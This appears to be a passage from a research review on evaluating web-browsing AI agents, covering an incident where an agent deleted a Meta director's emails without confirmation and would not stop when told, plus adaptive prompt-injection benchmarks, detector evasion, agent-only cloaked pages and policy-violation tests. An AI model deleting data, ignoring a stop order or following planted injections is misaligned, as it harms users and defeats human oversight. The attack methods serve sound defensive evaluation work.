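A snapshot test could have revealed part of this failure. An evaluator could save Instacart's checkout page, give the agent Fowler's request, and count how often it tries to place the order without asking. Because the confirmations failed only occasionally, the evaluator would have to repeat the test many times. But a test built from recordings of people would probably not include that page. A person who was asked to find cheap eggs would compare prices and stop, so the recording would end before checkout.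 A saved page might also omit the hidden fees if the shopper has to open a menu to see them.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent managing the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, started deleting messages even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It kept going when she tried to stop it from her phone, and she had to run to the computer it was working on, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

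Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said the agent had deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete emails. It is also unclear whether she could recover them, so the deletion may have been hard to reverse but not permanent.

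Yue had already tested the agent on a separate inbox, where it worked well for weeks. She suspected that the larger size of her real inbox had triggered context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In compaction, the harness shortens the record of a long session so that the model can keep working. The shortened record may have left out her instruction to check first.

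If that explanation is right, the test inbox made the agent look safe when it wasn't, even though the inbox responded to everything the agent did. A saved inbox page with a fresh set of instructions would have missed the problem too, because the instruction to confirm would still have been in the model's context. An evaluator who suspected compaction could run a long session, let the harness shorten the record, and then show the agent a saved page with a delete button. That would show whether the agent still asks for permission, but not whether it would stop when told to once it had started deleting.

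## Attackers who revise their attacks

Nobody was trying to make Yue's agent delete her email, but some people on the open web want agents to misbehave, and they can revise an attack that fails. Someone who plants a request for passport numbers in a customer review on the rail site can reword the review if no numbers arrive and wait for the next agent. A test with a static attack includes only the first version of that review.

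The argument for testing against attackers who revise their attacks came from image recognition. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo* that many defences for image classifiers held up against fixed attacks but failed once researchers adapted the attacks to them. A 2020 study later broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Using several kinds of automated search and human testers, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. According to Ma and colleagues, these attackers had a lot of help, including full knowledge of the defence, access to its internal scores and the agent's reasoning, and advice from human experts. The results are therefore good evidence that a determined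 attacker can break these defences, but not good evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would. Nasr and colleagues also didn't test defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

An evaluator can describe a static attack by publishing it. In an adaptive test, the attacker searches for an attack that works, so the result depends on who is searching and under what conditions. The evaluator has to state what the attacker knows about the agent and its defences, and what the attacker learns from each failure. On the rail site, an attacker can count the passport numbers that arrive but can't normally see why other agents ignored the request. The result also depends on the number of attempts and the definition of success. Success might mean that the agent opens the attacker's page, starts filling in a form there, or submits it, and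 one success in 64 tries might or might not be enough.

Three benchmarks from 2026 take quite different approaches. BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive part of the work by Chen and colleagues, starts from injections found on real websites. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaptiveVPI, which tests defences for agents that look at screenshots. AutoDojo tests agents that handle banking, travel and messages through software tools instead of a browser.

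| | BrowseSafe-Adapt | AdaptiveVPI | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The page and the user's task | The website, the user's task and how the defence works | The text around the injection and the general kinds of defence that exist |
| Feedback | A review of what the agent did and which parts of the goal it missed | The agent's result and the defence's response | The number of user requests on which the attack worked |
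| Budget | 64 attempts per task | 10 attempts per page, including the original | 6 new injections per target |
| Success | Any one attempt reaches the goal | The chosen page reaches the goal, averaged over three new runs | The agent carries out the attacker's action, averaged over user requests |

These differences make the success rates hard to compare. BrowseSafe-Adapt counts an attack that worked once, even though it might fail if the evaluator ran it again. AdaptiveVPI picks the best page from the search and then runs it three more times, so its success rate is closer to the risk for the next user who visits that page.

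AdaptiveVPI also measures success at three levels: whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, whether it interacts with that page, and whether it completes the attacker's goal by entering login details, granting a permission or downloading a file. Success rates can differ widely between these levels. In one test with fixed attacks, agents protected by a defence called SnapGuard reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of runs and never interacted with it, but they completed the attacker's goal in 24.3% of all runs because the downloads needed only one click and no visit to another page.

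BrowseSafe-Adapt gives its attacker more feedback than a stranger would get from other people's agents. But a real attacker can also get feedback by subscribing to the product those people use, pointing it at their own page, and watching what it does. Once the attack works, they can publish it.

### Seven agents and 1,024 tasks

For each task, Chen and colleagues set up a sandbox with the page, tools, files, messages and invented private data that the agent needed. The search started with the original injection and stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts. They used an automatic check, with criteria set in advance, to determine whether the agent had reached the attacker's goal.

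Some goals required changing only the agent's answer, such as getting it to recommend the wrong train. Others required changing the state of the sandbox, which is comparable to getting the agent to book that train. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last three columns cover revised attacks, with up to 64 attempts per task.

| Agent | Fixed injection | Revised, state-changing goals | Revised, answer-only goals | Revised, all goals |
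|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The fixed injections were almost useless for telling these agents apart. They worked in 5 of the 1,024 tasks against GPT-5.5 and in 6 each against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. After the attacker revised the injections, success rates against the same three agents ranged from 65% to 95%. The fixed injections worked against Claude Sonnet 5 in 21 tasks, about four times as many as for GPT-5.5, but it was by far the hardest agent to attack successfully once the attacker could revise.

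The earlier comparison of flagging and following injections also favoured GPT-5.5, because Sonnet 5 followed injections it had flagged ten times as often as GPT-5.5 did. Against an attacker with 64 attempts, however, GPT-5.5 would have made unwanted changes to accounts or files more than three times as often as Sonnet 5. A developer with only the two static results would probably have felt confident choosing GPT-5.5.

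The state-changing goals are closest to the purchases and deletions that worry users most, and the agents differ most on them. Even so, this attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 7.90% of such tasks, or about one in 13. Answer-only attacks can also do harm if the user acts on the answer.

Chen and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attacks on the newest models from their detection test, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those models may resist revised attacks much better than the seven they did test, but detection scores are poor evidence that they would.

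### Repeating an attack and revising it

It's tempting to estimate the effect of many attempts from the fixed-attack rate. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula has the same form as the one for at least one unsafe step in a long task. For Sonnet 5, with p = 2.05% and k = 64, it gives about 73%, but the observed rate was 31%. For GPT-5.5, with p = 0.49%, it gives about 27%, but the observed rate was 65%. The static score therefore predicts neither the level of risk nor which of the two agents is safer. For Kimi K2, the formula gives 31%, but the observed rate was 95%. The 93% prediction for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is almost exactly right, but this looks like a coincidence given how far off the others are.

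The formula fails partly because p is the share of tasks on which the first attempt worked, not the probability that an attempt will succeed on a given task. Sonnet 5's 2.05% could mean that every task had a 2.05% chance of going wrong on each attempt, in which case repeating the same injection 64 times would break 73% of them. It could also mean that 21 tasks always went wrong and the other 1,003 never did, in which case repeating the injection would still break only 2.05%. First-attempt results alone can't distinguish between these cases.

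When some tasks are riskier than others, repetition breaks a smaller share of them than it would if every task carried the same average risk. The formula therefore gives a ceiling for an attacker who keeps trying the same injection. GPT-5.5's observed rate of 65% is far above its ceiling of 27%. That ceiling is uncertain because it is based on only five successes, but even if the true average were 1.1%, near the top of the plausible range, the ceiling would be only about 51%. The revisions must have made the attacks more effective, because extra attempts alone would not explain the observed rate.

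Sonnet 5's result is below the formula's prediction, which suggests that its risk was concentrated in certain tasks. The overlap in failures between agents also suggests this. The attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, even though the search ran separately for each agent. Sonnet 5 failed on about 314 tasks, so on roughly nine in ten of the tasks where it failed, every other agent failed too. An evaluator who sampled few of those tasks would get a much lower rate for Sonnet 5.

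Most of the increase can come early in the search. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate rose from 4.00% on the first attempt to 78.91% within eight attempts, compared with the 28% given by the formula. The remaining 56 attempts added less than 15 percentage points. A short search can therefore reveal most of a weak agent's vulnerability, but stronger agents may need a longer one.

### Adding a detector

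Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this time using their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to check every page first. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and continued the task.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
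| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| State-changing goals, 64 attempts | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| User's task completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, which would look like strong protection in a static test. But of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, 848 came from pages the detector had let through. The search found versions that got past the detector and still worked on the agent.

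Whether the delay is worth having depends on how hard each attempt is for the attacker. If the rail company removes suspicious reviews and bans the accounts that post them, 17 attempts are harder to make than 10. If the attacker practises in private on their own copy of the product, the extra attempts require only time and usage fees. In both cases, the developer has to accept that the detector interferes with ordinary tasks every day.

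Users can't rely on noticing these attacks either. In 182 of the 194 state-changing attacks that succeeded despite the detector, the agent also completed the user's task. Someone who asked for a train ticket would have received the right one, with no sign that anything else had happened.

### Defences that fit the fixed attack

AdaptiveVPI lets researchers compare many defences. Zhang and colleagues built 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each page shows a pop-up over a picture of a real website, and the screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The attacker could revise each page using feedback from the defence.

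Revised attacks reached the attacker's goal in about 92% of runs for both kinds of agent, averaged over the defences. The fixed pages had already done so in about 81% of runs for the agent with the list and 78% for the screenshot-only agent, because most of the defences did almost nothing. The 92% figure alone therefore overstates the effect of revision. In 17 of the 21 combinations of agent and defence, revision added at most 7.3 percentage points. The table shows the other four.

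| Defence | Agent sees | Fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which looks for injections in screenshots | Screenshot and list | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks actions against the user's task | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples of resisting attacks | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard scored best against the fixed attacks by a wide margin, largely because the test pages happened to be plain. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, so the static test was partly measuring whether a page looked simple, which is a problem of construct validity. The revised attacks made this obvious, but an evaluator could also have found it by reading the alarms.

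The choice of fixed attack also greatly affects the results. When Zhang and colleagues used pop-ups from an older benchmark, in which the malicious request is explicit, several of the defences reduced the attacker's success to nearly zero. Someone who had tested only on those pop-ups would have judged the same products very differently.

Defenders can revise their detectors too. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero for both agents. But the retrained detector also raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other. The zero success rate is also a static result, because the comparison uses the original attack pages rather than pages an attacker had revised to evade the new detector.

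An attacker may not need access to the agent they want to attack. Pages revised against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked, without further changes, on agents running on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 84% to 95% of runs. Limiting how often someone can query a product therefore protects it less than the number of attempts in a test might suggest.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also compared static and adaptive attacks on several kinds of defence. For each defence, they took the highest success rate any attack achieved. On the model Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

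These increases are probably too large. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on 40 that they describe as a vulnerable subset. Some of the difference may therefore come from easier targets. A fairer comparison would use the static rate on the same 40 cases.

Their own defence trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using varied attacks that another model generates. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and their success rates averaged 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. So defences don't always fail adaptive tests, although 40 cases are too few to rule out a modest success rate for the attacks.

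### When revised attacks do worse

Revised attacks sometimes do worse than fixed ones. The table shows some of AutoDojo's results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The first three defences are filters that remove suspicious text, and the last three restrict what the agent can do.

| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
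| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The lower rates are partly due to a rule of the test. Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what new attacks add, so AutoDojo has to return an injection it wrote itself, even if an existing one works better. The static attack is a blunt command, which is often the most effective approach when nothing filters it out. A real attacker could use whichever version worked best, so the risk to users is at least as high as the higher of the two figures. The fall from 58.6% to 52.4% therefore doesn't mean that an undefended agent is safer than it looked.

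The results for the defences that restrict actions are more encouraging. CaMeL and ROPE track where the values in an action came from. If the account number in a payment came from an untrusted document and not from the user, rewording the document doesn't change where the number came from. So there is reason to expect these defences to hold against attacks nobody has tried yet, provided their rules are right. However, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 66.7% without any defence to 26.3%. With ROPE, the agent completed 59.6%.

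More feedback didn't always help the attacker. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate rose from 26.0% with two rounds of revision to 30.8% with twelve. But when Ma and colleagues also told the attacker why each attempt had failed and gave it the filter's scores, the rate after six rounds was 23.4%, compared with 28.0% without that information. They think the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that were less effective on the agent. Giving the attacker more information therefore doesn't necessarily bring an evaluation's result closer to the worst case.

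The wording of the user's request also mattered. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but a higher rate makes sense, because an agent told to buy a ticket for the 08:02 train to Edinburgh has less reason to follow instructions in a document than one told to deal with everything in an inbox. A test made up of precise requests may therefore underestimate the risk to people who delegate more loosely.

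Sometimes an adaptive search finds no successful attack. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) train a model to behave the same way whether or not an injection is present. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tool-use tasks that AutoDojo also builds on, this training reduced the static attack's success rate against Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. They also tried PISmith, a program that trains another model to write injections. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues limit their claims of robustness to static attacks.

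That restraint seems right, because a failed search is evidence only about that search at that budget. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, PISmith did substantially better when they gave it the full training schedule its developers had used. A search that starts with no partial successes may succeed from a better starting point.

Two adaptive tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very different results. On AgentDojo, without any defence, AutoDojo's static attack succeeded against the model 0.3% of the time, and six rounds of revision raised this only to 1.8%. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, put far more effort into attacking the same model. They used two automated attackers and paid seven human experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work in total. The experts could see the agent's responses and actions. At least one of the resulting attacks worked in 97.6% of cases,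 compared with a success rate of 1.5% for their fixed attacks.

These figures come from different subsets of tasks, so the gap isn't a precise measure of effort. But a developer could truthfully describe either 1.8% or 97.6% as the result of an adaptive test on AgentDojo. In the tougher test, the rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% when the harness converted untrusted text into images before the model read it. That drop is much better evidence for a defence than a low score against fixed attacks, though the conversion doesn't protect against attacks that are already in images.

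### Frozen pages with changing attacks

None of these attacks needed a live website. BrowseSafe-Adapt uses saved pages, while AdaptiveVPI uses a single picture of each website as a background and runs the attacker's pages on the evaluator's own computer. In AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues also froze part of the path when they scored the detectors and action checks. They replayed runs recorded without a defence and cut each one off at the first alarm.

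In BrowseSafe-Adapt, attack success rates rose steeply while the page stayed frozen, so the static test's main error came from freezing the attack. Evaluators can fix this and still keep the low cost, repeatability and safety of saved pages.

Freezing the page may still make a difference, but none of these studies ran the same revised attacks on saved and live versions of a page, so the size of that effect is unknown. On a live site, a planted review might drop to the second page before the agent arrives, or moderators might remove it. A saved page always shows the attack, which could make the agent look more vulnerable than it is in practice.

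### Pages that only agents see

A saved page also can't change depending on who is visiting. A live website can guess whether a person or a program is controlling the browser from the details the browser reports about itself, the network it connects from, and the timing of clicks and typing. The site can then send people and programs different pages.

Many reasons for treating agents differently from human visitors are harmless. A shop might show agents a simpler page, or block them to protect its stock from resellers. An attacker could use the same ability to show an injection only to agents. A user who later opened the page to find out what had gone wrong would see ordinary content, such as a list of trains, and so would moderators and security researchers using normal browsers.

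A snapshot's contents therefore depend on who saved it. People recorded the pages in Mind2Web, so any content meant only for agents would be missing. A deployed browser agent had read the production pages in *BrowseSafe++*, so they should include whatever the websites sent to that agent. But Chen and colleagues made each clean twin by leaving out the injection, not by visiting the same address as a person, so the pairs can't show how often a website treats people and agents differently. Google searched for injections in pages collected by Common Crawl's crawler, which a site might treat differently from both people and browser agents.

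To measure this, an evaluator would have to visit the same address at the same time with an ordinary browser and with the agent, and compare the pages they received. They would need to repeat the visits several times, because adverts, prices and layouts vary between visitors anyway. They should also run the agent with the product's normal browser and network connection, because a site that recognises only the test set-up, or only the agent that customers use, will give the evaluator pages that users never get.

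Recognising agents could also help attackers revise their attacks. An attacker who knows which visits came from agents can work out how many agents ignored an injection, as well as how many followed it. AutoDojo's attacker sees only the successes, so a site that recognises agents could give a real attacker better feedback than AutoDojo's attacker gets.

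## Tests on replica websites and model-generated pages

An attacker can keep revising an injection on a saved page, but with an ordinary snapshot the evaluator can't see what the agent would do after the attack works. If a planted review persuades the agent to choose the flexible fare, the evaluator can't tell whether it would go on to pay, because the snapshot has no working checkout. Testing that requires a website that responds to the agent's actions. Most evaluators build a replica, and some now have a model write each page as the agent browses.

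### Resets and server-side checks

WebArena and the tests based on it run working websites, including an online shop and a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, on the evaluator's own servers. When the agent clicks, the server updates its database and returns the resulting page. The evaluator can then check the database, as in the rail example, instead of comparing the agent's route with a recording.

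As on live sites, the evaluator has to undo one agent's changes before the next run. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe REEF, a benchmark with artificial versions of Skyscanner, Slack, Walmart and six other sites. Before each run, they clear everything the browser has stored, reload the site, and confirm that the attacker's goal hasn't already been met. If a user's profile were public from the start, an attack meant to make it public would seem to succeed even if the agent did nothing.

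After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal has been met at the end. A third checks for harmful effects that appeared during the run but were later undone. If an agent makes the user's profile public, notices and changes it back, it counts as having recovered, and the run doesn't add to the attack success rate. That is reasonable for a changed setting, but an evaluator worried about leaked data should count these runs too, since someone may have copied the data while the profile was public.

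Resets also let an evaluator run the same task with and without an attack. Across eight models, agents in REEF completed 61.9% of tasks without attacks and 44.4% when an attacker could learn from earlier runs. An attack can therefore keep an agent from completing the user's task even if the attacker gains nothing.

### Completing tasks without breaking rules

Replicas can also test whether an agent follows rules while doing ordinary work. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks on three sites: WebArena's GitLab and shop-administration sites, and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. Some policies require the agent to ask before deleting a record. Others forbid it from opening certain pages or inventing missing information. When rules conflict, the organisation's take priority over the user's, and the user's over the task's.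 For example, an agent should keep a new code repository private if company policy requires it, even if the user asks for a public one.

The main score is Completion under Policy, or CuP. Let C_t be 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, and let V_t be the number of policy violations in that task. Over T tasks,

CuP = (1/T) × Σ C_t × 1[V_t = 0]

where the last term is 1 if there were no violations and 0 if there were any. Three open-source agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but their average CuP was only 15.0%. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore broke at least one policy.

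The agents may still have obeyed most individual policies. Tasks average about eight policies, and an agent with a 94% chance of obeying each one, independent of the others, would obey all eight on only 61% of tasks. CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Part of that fall may be due to harder tasks, because CuP also drops when an agent doesn't finish.

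CuP is a poor measure of harm by itself, because an agent that gives up at the rail checkout scores zero, and so does one that buys the wrong ticket. Levy and colleagues therefore also report a risk ratio for each type of policy, which divides the number of violations, including those in failed tasks, by the number of policies of that type. The ratio can still make a weak agent look safe, because an agent that gets lost early rarely reaches the pages where it could break a rule.

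The most common policies require consent or forbid inventing information, partly because these rules are easy to check automatically. Policies on security and error handling are rarer because each needs a specially prepared page. A low total number of violations is therefore better evidence that an agent asks for permission than that it copes with attacks.

### Agents that started the attack but didn't finish it

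*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests prompt injections from start to finish on replicas of GitLab and Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can post an issue or a comment but can't change the layout or add a pop-up. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner, and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two simple user tasks and two styles of injection gives 84 cases.

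A judge model assessed whether the injection had diverted the agent from the user's task in each run. A separate rule checked whether the final state of the site met the attacker's goal. The table shows some results for agents without an added warning in their instructions. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Agent's model | Diverted | Attacker's goal reached | Diverted runs that reached the goal |
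|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with web content marked as low priority | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, with page text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one of the user tasks to learn what happened between the diversion and the end of the run. In nearly half the cases, its first action after encountering the injection helped the attacker. Afterwards it sometimes returned to the user's task, but it often clicked on something irrelevant even when its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal, a pattern they call "security through incompetence".

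The danger of relying on it is clearer if the attack success rate is split into three parts:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent reads the injection) × P(diverted, if it reads it) × P(finishes, if diverted)

In WASP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an attack success rate of only 3.6% because it finished only about 7% of the attackers' tasks it started. If a later version were just as easy to divert but finished 90% of them, the rate would rise to about 48%, although the agent would be no more likely to start following injections. Developers work hard to improve an agent's ability to finish tasks, because it needs the same skill for the user's own tasks.

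WASP's evidence that competence affects whether an agent finishes an attack comes mainly from o1, which was the best of the tested agents at ordinary WebArena tasks (21%) and the most likely to finish an attack. The other agents fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more likely than GPT-4o to finish an attack it had started, although it completed only 2% of the ordinary tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%. But each agent finished only three to five attacks, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

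An agent can also look safe because it never reads the injection. One of WASP's user tasks is to comment "we are working on it" on an issue, which an agent can do without reading the description that contains the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) changed the task so that the right comment depends on whether the description mentions critical data loss.

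### What happened as agents improved

The simplest way to test the prediction is to make the same model more capable. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) does this with robot arms instead of websites. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm with low reasoning effort, unsafe instructions and injections led to an unsafe outcome in 72.2% of cases. With high effort, the rate was 94.3%. The rate hardly changed between low and medium effort, but the overall increase is what we would expect if the model had been failing at some harmful tasks only because they were difficult.

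Newer models may also have become harder to divert on websites. REEF records whether an agent clicks a planted lure, such as a pop-up or advert, and whether the attacker achieves their goal.

| Model | Clicked a planted lure | Attacker's goal reached, all attack types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9% | 15.2% |

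The columns cover different attacks, and the second also includes malicious text added to the user's own request. That text succeeded about a third of the time against each of the two newest models. These models almost never clicked the lures, so incompetence can't explain why attacks on web pages usually failed against them. Huang and colleagues point out that resisting one route of attack doesn't make a model robust to the others. Revised injections also often succeeded against some 2026 agents, which is another reason for caution.

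GPT-4o's results also suggest that its failure to finish most attacks in WASP depended partly on the attacker. In REEF, it clicked 83.3% of pop-up lures, and 42.3% of pop-up attacks succeeded, about one for every two clicks. In WASP, the same model finished only 8% of the attacks it started. REEF's artificial sites may be easier to use, and its attacker can place a second instruction on the page that the lure opens. A real attacker can also make up for a clumsy agent by giving it directions at each step or choosing a simpler goal. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) extends WASP with a goal that requires only opening the attacker's web address.

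Weak agents aren't always safer, either. In *MobileProbe* (2026), attacks on phone agents succeeded more often than average on tasks the agents couldn't complete even without an attack, possibly because an agent unsure about its next step is more likely to follow instructions on the screen. Greater competence could therefore make an agent harder to divert but more dangerous once diverted, and whether it makes the agent safer overall depends on which effect is larger.

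A cautious evaluator can count diversion as a successful attack, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does with WASP. This avoids rating an agent as safe when it was merely too incompetent to complete the attack, but it treats one wrong click and a deleted project as equally bad. Reporting the rates of both diversion and completed attacks is more informative.

### The harness as well as the model

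Another approach is to test separately whether the agent could have done what the attacker wanted. Researchers at Fudan University added this step in the second version of their tests. The first version, *WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 1,226 tasks, each in its own resettable container, that involve malicious user requests, injections and deceptive designs. Later in 2026, *Harness Matters* introduced its successor, WebTrap Farm, which has 505 attack tasks and the attack-free twins described earlier.

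Both tests record what happens on the page instead of relying on the agent's logs. A script in each page reports when the agent clicks a labelled button or types into a labelled field. If an agent writes that it won't share a card number and then enters it anyway, the script detects the entry. The method also works for commercial agents whose developers don't reveal internal logs. However, it covers only the elements that someone thought to label, and it records a click on a download button but not what the file would do.

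WebTrap Park's score is 100% minus the attack success rate, so an agent gains points whenever the attack fails, whatever the reason. WebTrap Farm leaves out attack tasks where the attack fails and the agent also fails the twin. Suppose that in 100 attack tasks, an agent does the unsafe thing in 30, avoids it and completes the twin in 40, and avoids it but fails the twin in 30. Its attack success rate is 30% by WebTrap Park's method. WebTrap Farm leaves out the last 30 tasks, which makes the rate 30/70, or 43%.

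Leaving out the tasks an agent can't do narrows the gap between Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0, two open-source harnesses that Wu and colleagues tested with seven models. Agent-E was capable enough on 61% of tasks and Skyvern 2.0 on 85%. On those tasks, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with Agent-E and 42% with Skyvern 2.0, about twice as often. The older method counts all tasks, which gives rates of about 12% and 36%, a threefold difference. The all-task rate fairly describes the risk today, but the newer rate is a better guide to what might happen after an update that makes the agent more capable.

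The choice of harness also changes which model looks safest. The table shows how often agents avoided the unsafe action on tasks they were capable of doing.

| Harness | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 83.8% | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 61.9% | 91.6% | 74.9% |
| Browser Use, text version | 60.9% | 73.2% | 60.8% |
| SeeAct | 57.5% | 69.0% | 56.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 42.9% | 77.6% | 50.7% |

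Claude Opus 4.5 did best with four of these harnesses and worst with Agent-E. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's result by 41 percentage points. A statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tasks found strong effects for the harness, the model and the combination of the two. A developer therefore can't take a model's result in one harness as evidence about a product that uses another.

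An upgrade to the harness can also make an agent less safe. Skyvern 2.0 was less safe than Skyvern 1.0 with all seven models, although it completed more of the tasks than any other harness. The rates exclude tasks the agents couldn't do, so greater competence probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Agents using SeeAct took the unsafe action in 49.4% of the cases designed for injection attacks when the page contained an injected instruction, and in 50.0% when it didn't. For example, an agent might fill in a credit-card field on a course-selection page because it looked like part of the form. Wu and colleagues suggest that an obvious injection can even alert the model to danger. An evaluator who saw only the attacked pages might blame the injection for a mistake the agent would have made anyway.

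### Pages written by a model

Building a replica takes a lot of work, and each new task needs a site that supports it. A model that has learned to predict web pages can avoid this work by generating the next page itself. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) used one called WebWorld-14B. It receives the history of pages and actions, along with the agent's latest action, and writes the next page as structured text, without a website or database behind it.

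They used this simulator to train a small agent based on the model Qwen3.5-4B. In the first stage, another model wrote new tasks and received the highest reward for those the agent solved about half the time. In the second stage, an attacker model planted one injection in each run. The attacker earned a reward only if the agent had completed the task without the injection but failed with it. The agent trained on both attacked and clean tasks.

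Hashmi and colleagues then tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks. Each page contains the records and rules needed to work out the right entries, two fields the agent must leave alone, and two buttons it must not click, "Save draft" and "Reset all". In the simulator, a judge model decided whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers also served the starting pages as ordinary web pages in a Chromium browser, where a program checked the submitted form and whether the agent had changed the protected fields or clicked the forbidden buttons.

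| Measure | Where | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, according to the judge | Simulator | 74.89% | 79.33% | 81.33% |
| Submitted form passes the strict check | Real browser | 25.56% | 44.44% | Not tested |
| Completed under attack by the trained attackers | Simulator | 48.07% | 54.34% | 57.48% |
| Completed under attack by Kimi-K3 | Simulator | 23.00% | Not reported | 30.72% |

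The browser results are good evidence that the agent learned something real in the first stage. But the 81.33% and 44.44% figures come from different versions of the agent and from tests that measured different things. The "real browser" also displayed the same artificial pages as the simulator, so the 44.44% isn't a success rate on commercial websites.

Hashmi and colleagues tested robustness to attack only in the simulator. In the more demanding test, the agent faced Kimi-K3, a frontier model that hadn't taken part in the training. The agent did better against it after training but still completed less than a third of the tasks. These figures also measure lost usefulness more than harm, because an agent that runs out of steps is counted as failing just like one that clicks "Reset all". Nobody checked whether each task was still possible after the injection.

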